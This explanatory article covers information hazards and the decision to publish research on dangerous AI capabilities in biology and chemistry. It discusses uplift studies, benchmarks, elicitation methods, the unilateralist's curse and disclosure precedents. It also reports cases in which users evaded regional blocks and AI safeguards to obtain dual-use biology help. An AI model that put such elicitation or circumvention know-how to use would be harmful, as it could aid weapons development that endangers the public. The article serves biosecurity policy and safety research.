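# Information hazards and the publication of research on dangerous AI capabilities

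## What is an information hazard, and which kinds do language models raise?

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted such risks into kinds. States kept weapon designs secret and hospitals kept patients' records private long before the term existed. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the term because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer expert questions in biology and chemistry. Anyone who measures that ability has to decide how much to publish.

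Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning people can use it for good or to cause serious harm. A developer testing whether its model would help someone make a weapon starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help them. It can then score the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, or run an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability with prompting, tools and extra training, which is called elicitation. The developer describes the model and its safety tests in a model report, which some companies call a system card or model card.

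### Bostrom's typology

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Because possible spread counts, even a document in a safe can be a hazard. The harm need not involve ill will, since some information hurts the person who learns it. Bostrom deliberately excludes harm from false beliefs, as when people take a carcinogenic drug because they think it is safe. This exclusion matters for language models because they make mistakes. A chatbot that gives a would-be poisoner a recipe that fails has not created an information hazard, nor has one that harms a patient by inventing a dose.

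Bostrom first classifies information hazards by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. He also counts the bare demonstration that something is possible as an idea hazard.

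An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to ideas or data that are already public. An adversary has many possible ways of doing harm to search through, and anyone who points out the promising ones has done part of that search for them. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, they signal that viral weapons are worth considering. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

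His remaining modes are less direct. A template hazard arises when people copy a pattern, such as the habits of a bad role model. A signaling hazard arises from what an act reveals about the person who does it. For example, able academics may avoid a topic that attracts crackpots because they fear looking like crackpots, and the topic then goes unstudied. An evocation hazard comes from how something is described, because a vivid description can trigger mental states that a dry one would not. Debates about AI and weapons are almost entirely about data, idea and attention hazards.

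Bostrom also classifies information hazards by the effect of the information. This second classification has more than twenty entries, of which enemy, development and norm hazard matter most here. Enemy hazard is the risk that an actual or potential enemy grows stronger by obtaining information. Often the victim produced the information, as when a country invents a weapon, the plans leak, and an enemy uses the weapon against that country's soldiers in the next war. Development hazard is the risk that progress in a field gives people harmful capabilities, and it doesn't presuppose a particular enemy. In 2011 Bostrom pointed to DNA synthesis machines, which were becoming better and easier to obtain while the genomes of dangerous pathogens were in the public domain.

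Norm hazard is the risk that true information will weaken a useful norm that survives only because people expect others to keep it. For example, honesty is an advantage where most people believe that corruption is rare. If they learn that bribery is common, honesty begins to look foolish, and the whole society may end up worse off.

Every piece of hazardous information can be classified both by its mode of transfer and by its effect. A pathogen's sequence is a data hazard under the first classification. Under the second, it is an enemy hazard for someone worried about one hostile state, and a development hazard for someone worried about what any competent laboratory could do with it.

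Bostrom catalogues these harms but says he will not try to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not settle whether anyone should withhold it, and he does not prescribe a response.

### Four sources of hazard around a model

People who worry about information hazards from AI may mean the knowledge a model can give its users, the questions in a benchmark, the method testers used to elicit a capability, or the published finding that the model has that capability. Each is a different type of hazard in the typology.

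Using a model spreads the knowledge inside it, regardless of what researchers publish. A chatbot that supplies exact details creates a data hazard. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) attributes the dual-use potential of models to their combined ability to retrieve knowledge, explain it and apply it to a situation the user describes. A model can also create an attention hazard using only public facts, by telling a user which of many options deserves the effort and so sparing them the search. It would create an idea hazard if it came up with something nobody had published, which the same paper treats as a looming prospect. Transcripts of such conversations also carry the hazard. Dance reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had shared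 some of his exchanges with chatbots but withheld others as too dangerous.

Benchmark questions, with their answers, are mainly a data hazard. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) warned that other people could fine-tune a model on them, training it further to be good at the dangerous task the benchmark measures. Questions without answers are safer, but a reader can still learn where the difficulties lie from a list of the problems that experts consider most relevant to weapons, which is an attention hazard. Developers also keep questions secret for a reason that has little to do with misuse, which is that questions circulating online end up in training data, and a model's score on them is then no longer a good measure of its ability.

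Elicitation methods are hazardous because they tend to work on more than one model. Shevlane and colleagues advise caution over prompts and training data that could help a bad actor elicit the same ability from a similar model, especially where finding them took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A long prompt or a special dataset is a data hazard. Other methods can be described in a sentence, and hearing the idea is enough to use them. For example, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better at some tasks.

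The finding that a model is capable can be hazardous even with every detail removed. Shevlane and colleagues feared that results might spur investment in new weapons programs. They repeated the observation that in the 1940s the most valuable secret of the atomic bomb was that it would work. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that language models can let people with limited bioscience training perform at or above expert level. They described this result as a potential "barrier-lowering" attention hazard and left out operational detail.

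That label is arguable, because Bostrom's attention hazard concerns things already known, and he classifies a demonstration that something can be done as an idea hazard. Which label fits depends on what the reader believed beforehand. The study teaches a hostile group something new if the group had dismissed chatbots, but adds only emphasis if the group already assumed they would help.

Shevlane and colleagues also point out that a developer may learn from a competitor's results that it is falling behind, and then sacrifice safety to catch up. This is close to a norm hazard if caution in the industry depends on each company expecting the others to be careful. Shevlane and colleagues also list as hazardous information models that researchers deliberately train to be dangerous in order to study them, and compare the more inventive work of this kind to gain-of-function research, in which virologists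 give a pathogen new abilities.

### An imaginary report, part by part

Suppose a laboratory recruits forty people without training in biology, gives half of them a chatbot, and asks all of them to work through written tasks related to a biological weapon. Its report might contain the following parts.

| Part of the report | What it contains | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | People with the chatbot completed twice as many tasks | Attention hazard, or idea hazard for readers who had thought it impossible |
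| Participant profile | Education, laboratory experience, familiarity with chatbots | Almost none |
| Task list | The steps on which the laboratory tested people | Attention hazard in outline, data hazard in full |
| Grading rubric | What a correct answer to each task must include | Data hazard |
| Elicitation method | Prompts, tools and extra training | Data hazard if printed in full, idea hazard if one simple trick did most of the work |

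The rubric is the most worrying part because it is in practice an answer key, but an author could easily mistake it for routine methodology. An author who cuts the chatbot's replies from the paper but prints the rubric in an appendix may have published the more reliable set of instructions, since the replies contain errors and experts have checked the rubric.

The risk of publishing the task list depends on its level of detail. "Participants answered questions about planning and troubleshooting" reveals almost nothing. The full wording, in order, amounts to an expert's breakdown of the project into steps, and it may also contain technical specifics. The participant profile offers an attacker almost nothing, but readers need it to interpret the headline result, because a doubling among complete novices would mean something very different from a doubling among trained virologists.

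### Two uses of one term

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) quotes Bostrom's definition of "information hazards" but uses the term mainly for privacy risks rather than weapons. A model can leak private facts from its training data or correctly infer them. One of the paper's examples is Lee Luda, a chatbot made by the company ScatterLab, which gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data.

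The taxonomy separates leaking private information from inferring it because the remedies differ. A leak occurs because the model has stored training data, and technical changes to training may prevent it. A model can also correctly infer private information about a person whose private data are not in the training set, so prevention may have to focus on the particular application and the inferences it allows. The taxonomy places help with weapons in a separate category, "Malicious Uses," with disinformation and fraud. The boundary is not quite clean, because the discussion of information hazards also covers military secrets and security gaps in software.

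Later authors shifted the emphasis from private information to dangerous knowledge. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* uses Bostrom's definition to introduce a discussion of dangerous dual-use knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues use his vocabulary to describe a result about biological expertise. His definition is wide enough to cover both kinds of information, though a leaked address endangers the person who lives there, while weapons knowledge endangers strangers who have no connection with the conversation.

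### Esvelt's test with mirror bacteria

It is hard to test whether a model could reveal a new idea hazard, as opposed to repeating a known one. The tester needs a dangerous idea that experts have checked, that no model met in training, and that the tester can safely discuss afterwards. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, took advantage of a brief period in which he had one. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiation and nuclear.)

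The idea concerned mirror life. Biological molecules typically occur in only one of two mirror-image forms. Amino acids, for example, are left-handed, and DNA is right-handed. A mirror organism would have all of them reversed. Nobody has made one, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), though scientists estimate that mirror bacteria may be possible within decades. In December 2024 scientists called for a moratorium on the research, and a 299-page technical report explained why mirror bacteria might be catastrophic for multicellular life. Esvelt, who co-wrote the report, writes that all 43 people who wrote the report and a companion article had started out as skeptics, which suggests that the danger was far from obvious.

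Before the report came out, Esvelt recruited twelve people with graduate training in biology who did not know about it. He gave each of them an hour to answer questions about what would follow from the release of a mirror version of the common bacterium *E. coli*. Ten, chosen at random, used web search and Claude Sonnet 3.5, then a recent Anthropic model. The other two used web search alone. Esvelt then put the questions himself to Sonnet and to a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, for fifteen minutes, trying not to reveal what he knew. Copies of Sonnet graded all the answers out of 100, using a rubric he based on the technical report. For comparison, they also graded a 2010 magazine article on mirror cells.

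The ten biologists with Sonnet averaged 28.5 points and the two without it averaged 43.5, while the magazine article scored 36. When Esvelt asked the questions, Sonnet's summary scored 80.2 and Haiku's scored 5. Sonnet's mistaken claim that the bacterium would be unable to grow misled the biologists most often, and they largely accepted it. Esvelt kept asking for examples and reappraisals.

From this, Esvelt proposes four stages. At Stage 1, a model cannot reason correctly about a threat even when the person prompting it is an expert who knows the answer (Haiku). At Stage 2, it can, but only when prompted by such an expert (Sonnet). A Stage 3 model could reveal the threat to an expert who did not know of it, and a Stage 4 model could reveal it to someone with no relevant skill. In Bostrom's terms, a Stage 2 model returns the idea only to people who already have it, so the idea does not spread.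 From Stage 3 on, the model is a source of idea hazards. Esvelt hopes Stage 2 can serve as a warning, but he adds that the stages have no sharp boundaries and may differ from threat to threat, and that a new model could skip one.

The comparison between the groups is almost no evidence of whether Sonnet helped, hindered or made no difference. Two people are too few, and given the spread of the scores that Esvelt printed, the gap would have had to be roughly 60 points to be significant on the usual test. The contrast between 80 and 5 is stronger evidence, but it rests on one conversation with each model, and Esvelt concedes that he may have leaked hints or helped one model more than the other. Sonnet also graded its own work, though that probably did not create the whole gap, since the biologists' answers also drew heavily on Sonnet's text and scored poorly. Esvelt calls the experiment a case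 study, and it does show that one model, questioned by an expert who already knew of the danger, could describe a danger that the public had not yet heard of.

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat with newer models, and Sonnet 3.5 is now more than two years old. On Failure States' *Can Large Language Models Identify Novel Threats?* announces conversations with several models about mirror life, but it is about how models decide to refuse, and the first installment has no results. Repeating the original test would be difficult because the technical report is public. Later models may have learned the answer from it, so a new test would need an answer that is still secret.

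Some looser evidence suggests that models have since improved. In May 2025 Esvelt, in slides titled *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, reported the first case he had seen of a model showing Stage 3 ability, on a different problem and using a biological fact he had not known. This is one expert's account of one exchange, with no comparison group. Anthropic's 2026 *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers the more capable Mythos 5, puts Mythos 5 below the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1. According to an outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, that conclusion depends mostly on the model's failure to supply expert-level ideas, strategic judgment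 and well-calibrated advice when testers tried to misuse it. Esvelt was trying to measure something close to the first of these, the ability to come up with ideas.

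## When does publishing a finding about dangerous capabilities do more harm than good?

Bostrom's categories describe how a finding could cause harm. To decide whether to publish it, a researcher also has to ask how much publication would raise the chance of that harm, and what good it would do. In its simplest form, the rule is to publish if

B > Δp × H

Here B is the expected benefit of publishing, H is the harm that misuse would cause, and Δp is how much publishing raises the chance of misuse, given what would have become known anyway.

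Suppose a laboratory finds that a chatbot gives good advice about a dangerous virus. Publishing the finding would save 50 lives on average, because developers and health agencies would prepare better, but it would also increase the probability of misuse by Δp. If misuse would kill a million people, the expected deaths from publishing equal the lives saved when Δp is 50 divided by 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. If Δp is lower than that, the laboratory should publish. These numbers are invented, but when the possible harm is a pandemic, the decision will usually depend on a very small probability.

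### The trouble with measuring Δp

No present study could measure a probability that small. A direct test would have people attempt the misuse from start to finish and count the successes, which nobody could ethically do. Even if everyone failed, the test would need about 60,000 participants to show with 95% confidence that the true success rate was below 1 in 20,000. With only twenty participants, all of whom failed, the true rate could still be almost 14% at the same confidence level. If 1% of people succeeded without help, detecting a rise of 1 in 20,000 would take around 60 million people in each group.

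Uplift studies also don't measure Δp directly, because the experimenter asks every participant to try, whereas Δp depends on how a publication affects people who might never have tried. Researchers can only guess at this effect, perhaps by breaking it into steps. Say there is a 1 in 10 chance that a capable and hostile group reads the paper, a 1 in 50 chance that the paper changes the group's plans, and a 1 in 100 chance that the new plan succeeds where the old one would have failed. Then Δp is 1 in 50,000, and the expected loss of 20 lives is smaller than the benefit. Someone who puts the second chance at 1 in 10 gets an expected loss of 100 lives, which is larger than the benefit, and would decide against publishing.

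The benefit, B, is no easier to estimate. If it comes from better defences, it is also a tiny change in probability multiplied by an enormous harm. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for calculating an answer.

People also disagree about what to count as "known anyway". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, would count the chance that attackers discover the knowledge themselves, but not the chance that another researcher publishes it first. Otherwise each of ten groups could reason that the other nine will publish, put its own Δp near zero, and publish too. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. A group that does discount the harm because a rival will publish should at least discount the benefit too, since the rival's paper would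 also warn defenders.

### The case for restraint

Because a laboratory can publish a withheld finding later but can't undo publication, it has a reason to wait when Δp is so uncertain, even if the benefits of publishing look slightly larger than the harms. Waiting helps only if the laboratory expects to learn more in the meantime or if defenders can use the time. It does harm when the danger is already present and defenders don't know about it.

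A second reason for restraint is attention hazard, the risk created by drawing attention to dangerous ideas that are already public. A safety team that tests thirty methods and announces the three that worried it has done much of an attacker's searching, even if all three were in textbooks. Bostrom adds that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how much can be done with it, so further discussion can add to the risk.

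The third reason is that several teams may each decide independently whether to publish. Suppose ten teams make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The discovery stays secret only if all ten judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At least one team therefore publishes it about 65% of the time, even though all ten mean well.

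Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each agent estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value V is negative, the chance that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − F(−V)^N, where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. When V is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent acts 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents acts about half the time. The agent who acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

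If any one of ten reviewers can veto a safe and useful finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, they will block it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same problem in reverse, and cite United Nations Security Council vetoes as an example. The curse is therefore an argument against letting the most extreme judgement decide. A company that requires every department's approval may suppress too much for the same reason that ten independent teams publish too much.

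A majority vote does much better in both cases. It fails only if at least six of the ten are wrong, which happens about one time in 7,000 if their errors are independent. Real teams share training, literature and blind spots, so the actual improvement would be smaller. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the discovery would get out only 10% of the time, with or without a vote.

Voting and joint discussion also require the teams to know about one another, and describing a dangerous finding to nine other groups may be the kind of disclosure they are trying to avoid. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent can instead, without any communication, assume it is the most optimistic of the group and demand a larger margin before acting. In one version of their model, an agent on its own should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four agents should act only if its estimate is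 at least a full standard deviation above zero. As an example of collective restraint that worked, they cite American microbiologists, who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had settled safety guidelines the following year.

The most serious objection to deferring to the group comes from Bostrom and colleagues themselves, who say it is not at all clear that doing so would have been good historically. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes this as a concession that history does not support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past scholars may have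 been so deferential that some excess boldness helped. They suspect that such deference is weaker in modern science, which rewards originality and being first.

### The case for openness

Defenders cannot prepare for a danger they haven't heard of. A published finding lets other developers test their own models for the same ability, and gives health agencies and legislators a reason to act. It also lets outsiders correct mistakes, which matters when a company's claim that its model is safe or dangerous rests on tests that only the company has seen.

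Secrecy also benefits the people who administer it. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued in an essay on national security that access to secrets brings status, so insiders are prone to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz thought that even a country that cared only about military strength would do better with openness, at least in peacetime. His point applies to AI companies too, though their incentives are more mixed, because an alarming result can embarrass a company or advertise how powerful its model is.

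Suppression can also backfire, as the British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* did, and an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may put more effort into pursuing it. This is mainly an argument against conspicuous secrecy, since a laboratory that leaves a table out of a paper attracts less notice than a government that bans a book.

Bostrom ends his paper with two possible responses to information hazards and does not choose between them. One is to give up universities' professed unconditional commitment to truth and ask which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone, and which perhaps to impede. Outsiders would take part in these decisions because scholars tend to favour their own fields. The other is to stay loyal to free inquiry, because of its enormous past benefits and the dangers of controlling it, while admitting that some truths do harm.

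Bostrom suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for uncompromising openness is itself an information hazard, which he calls norm hazard. Norms of truth-seeking and honest reporting are fragile, and each convenient exception makes the next one easier. The strength of this argument depends on how fragile the norms are. Bostrom and colleagues mention that a group of scientific journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for information especially open to misuse, after two studies that some people thought could aid bioweapons development. Open publication in biology survived, so narrow exceptions that everyone knows about may do little damage. Unannounced omissions are probably worse for the norm, because readers can no longer assume that a paper is complete.

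### When defenders gain more than attackers

The harms and benefits of publishing a finding are hard to measure, so it helps to ask whether attackers or defenders could make better use of it. Shevlane and Dafoe propose asking whether each group would have found it anyway, whether they can understand and apply it, whether a fix exists, and how easily the fix would spread. Publication most helps attackers who have the skill to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

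These tests usually favour disclosing software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and owners could fix the problem only by replacing the locks, which was expensive. Some viruses may have no remedy at all, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that HIV still has no vaccine.

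The case of HAWK shows how well disclosure can work. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic, and was meant to resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a Claude model found an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the full method, with demonstration code, on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they could have doubled its parameters, but that this would have made it uncompetitive.

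In the formula, H was close to zero because nobody had deployed HAWK and the attack was practical only against a small version that its designers had set as a challenge. B was substantial because publication kept a scheme that was weaker than expected from becoming a standard. Δp was probably small. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a cryptographer who had worked on earlier attacks said that only one modest step had been missing, and a human reached similar results later that week.

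Biology differs from cryptography in nearly every respect. If a model found a change that helped a virus evade immunity, nobody could replace the human immune system as they could a broken cipher. Defenders would need to develop, test and distribute a vaccine, while an attacker who already had a laboratory might need only the idea. Cryptography also has hard cases, and Anthropic says researchers should consider what to do if a model breaks a system people already rely on.

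Findings about AI models fall somewhere between those about software and those about biology. If testers report that a hosted chatbot helps with weapons, its developer can add safeguards for every user at once, much like a patch. Nobody can do this once people have downloaded a model's weights, and any biological insight in the report remains usable whatever happens to the model. Shevlane and Dafoe, thinking mostly of fake text and cloned voices, tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

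### Two precedents

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. A US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods. News that such a virus was possible had already spread by the time the board voted, so the dispute was only about the data. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, partly because surveillance teams could use the data and nobody had a workable way to send the details only to those who needed them. Fouchier also explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had implied. The board reversed itself in March after seeing revised papers, though it split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's,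 and both papers were published in full.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released a small version first and larger ones over the following months, calling this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy to show that holding the model back was futile. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

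The students' copy shows that the delay could not have lasted long, but a short delay is worthwhile if someone uses it to fix the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe criticize both sides for borrowing their arguments from software security, where a vendor can write a patch. No one could release a similar fix to stop readers from being fooled by fake news.

### Anthropic's report on five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is a more recent test. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In four of them, researchers used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer service. One group sought help with a grant application for work, planned for a military institute, to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments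 on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third case, Claude drafted a grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox in about an hour. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins.

Anthropic described what Claude did in each case and how well its safeguards worked. The safeguards blocked the initial chikungunya requests and restricted the bird flu researcher to older, weaker models, but did little to impede the toxin work. The company said it was withholding the names of institutions and countries, as well as the specific agents and techniques. It said it was not alleging harmful intent and that naming the scientists could expose them to harm, so part of the secrecy protected people's privacy and was unrelated to weapons.

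Anthropic disclosed more about the biological agents than this suggests. It named chikungunya and described an H5 bird flu that kills about half of the people with confirmed infections, which Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, called H5N1. Experts have worried publicly about these viruses for years, so the names probably add little to Δp, though the techniques would have added more. Readers also learn that some dual-use research passed the safeguards, which is a modest attention hazard, but governments and other developers need to know that too.

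Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic published the web domains and network addresses that fraudsters had used. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, because defenders can block a domain as soon as its name is public, but most have nothing to block when a laboratory technique is published.

Experts disagreed about what the biology cases showed. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quoted two experts who had reviewed the report before its release. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world support for fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building pathogens.

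Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a weapons program. He said the pathogens are current public health threats and that the US military also studies infectious diseases. An anonymous expert thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks to get the same help as American and European researchers. Weber's description also goes further than that of Anthropic, which wrote that it did not take the cases as evidence of imminent biological threats.

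Gounder also quoted Tom Inglesby, head of the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, who praised Anthropic for detecting and disclosing the activity but stressed that it had done both voluntarily. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), he said the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

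The benefit of warning governments and other developers probably outweighed the small risk from what Anthropic published. Withholding names also had a drawback, because it left outsiders unable to settle the disagreement between Weber and Koblentz. Koblentz said he would judge whether research belongs to a weapons program by looking at the scientists' publications, their institution and its affiliations, their funding, and other evidence about the country, but he could not start without the names Anthropic had withheld.

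## How much do uplift studies and benchmarks publish, and what do they leave out?

Researchers who publish a finding still have to choose how much supporting detail to include. They leave details out for three main reasons, and readers often can't tell which one applied. The detail might help someone cause harm. It might spoil the test, because models could train on published questions and human participants could look up the answers. Or it might help a competitor, since a company's best elicitation methods are also commercially valuable.

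Even harmless benchmark questions sometimes need to be kept secret so that the test results stay valid. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers.

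The remedies differ too. A developer can remove a pathogen's name from a dangerous question, publish one sample from a test it wants to keep fresh, or show a commercially valuable method to an outsider in confidence. Roughly, the three reasons apply like this:

| Detail | Could it help an attacker? | Could it spoil the test? | Could it help a competitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of questions and answers | Often | Yes | Sometimes |
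| One sample question with sensitive words removed | Rarely | Hardly | No |
| Grading rubric | Often | Yes | Sometimes |
| Elicitation prompts and tools | Sometimes | No | Often |
| Number of questions, answer format, human scores | No | No | No |

Developers have no good reason to leave out anything in the last row, yet they sometimes do.

### Two studies of novices

In February 2026 two groups published large uplift studies with very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally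 block dangerous requests.

Four of those 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

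They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggested that a novice with a model was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a substantial benefit. People with models also tended to get further before failing, and more of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

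Zhang and colleagues instead gave 57 novices problems they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so novices with models were right about three and a half times as often. The improvement appears in the paper's abstract as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. If the 5% is exact, the odds ratio's 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 means that novices with models were right roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times as often.

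Even after this correction, the effect was larger in the computer study than in the laboratory trial. The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can answer a written question outright but can't handle cells for the person asking. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The groups also disclosed different things. Hong and colleagues published the tasks, the pass mark for each and the models participants used. They registered their plans in advance and made their analysis code public. They also reported changes that a skeptical reader might question. For example, after the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used models, they lowered the pass mark for producing a virus.

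The researchers could publish this much because they chose a virus that does not cause disease and five biologically unconnected tasks, so completing all of them would not produce anything dangerous. These choices also make the trial less like the threat it is supposed to represent. The data statement lists the registered plans but not participants' individual results or conversations with the models. The conversations would interest other researchers, but they are also the most likely place for hazardous information because the models' filters were off.

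An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorized it. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI developers) and the charitable funder Sentinel Bio, each had a seat on the board. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the trial's design, but don't explain which risks the board weighed or whether it asked for cuts.

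Zhang and colleagues named their eight benchmarks and reported the time limits, the models and even the degrees of the ten people who took the written tests. Participants had to promise not to share the questions. In an impact statement, the researchers acknowledged an attention hazard but argued that concealing the result would hide a fast-changing risk and slow the development of safeguards. This defence is reasonable because governments can act on the overall result without seeing the questions, which are what an attacker would want.

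The paper also discloses enough for readers to question one of its most striking claims. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. According to the body of the paper, however, these participants gave no indication of difficulty, which could include people who never mentioned the safeguards.

### A public benchmark and a restricted one

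The designers of two well-known benchmarks made opposite choices about secrecy. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) lists both among the three benchmarks used most often in developers' model reports.

In 2024, Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. They wanted other researchers to use it, partly to develop ways of making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. They therefore wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous material, as a proxy for it, and removed sensitive questions before releasing the rest.

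The other is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Its questions are about fixing problems in virology experiments, and many include images. The designers looked for questions whose answers are not on the internet and often depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up through practice. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. SecureBio described the test in a public paper but restricts access to the questions.

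WMDP's questions are public, so anyone can run the benchmark, check a company's score or object to a faulty answer. But models now score close to the maximum, and they may have memorized some of the answers. Ho and Berg also think that many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could help with a weapon, though a low score is reassuring. Filtering out the questions closest to the threat made this problem worse.

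Ho and Berg consider the virology test substantially more informative, but its questions are secret. Some are so specialized that they approach the limits of what experts agree on, so it would help to have many outsiders check the answers. Developers have also run different versions of the test, and readers who can't see the questions may not realize how much the version matters.

### The STREAM checklist

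*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a checklist of what a model report should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark. Its 28 criteria cover the threat model, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the human scores or other baseline, and the developer's interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

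Under the checklist, a developer can earn credit for a sample question with the sensitive parts removed, or for a withheld detail if an independent body has seen it and says so publicly. The checklist assesses only how a test is reported, so a bad test can score well if it is described clearly. It does not cover uplift studies.

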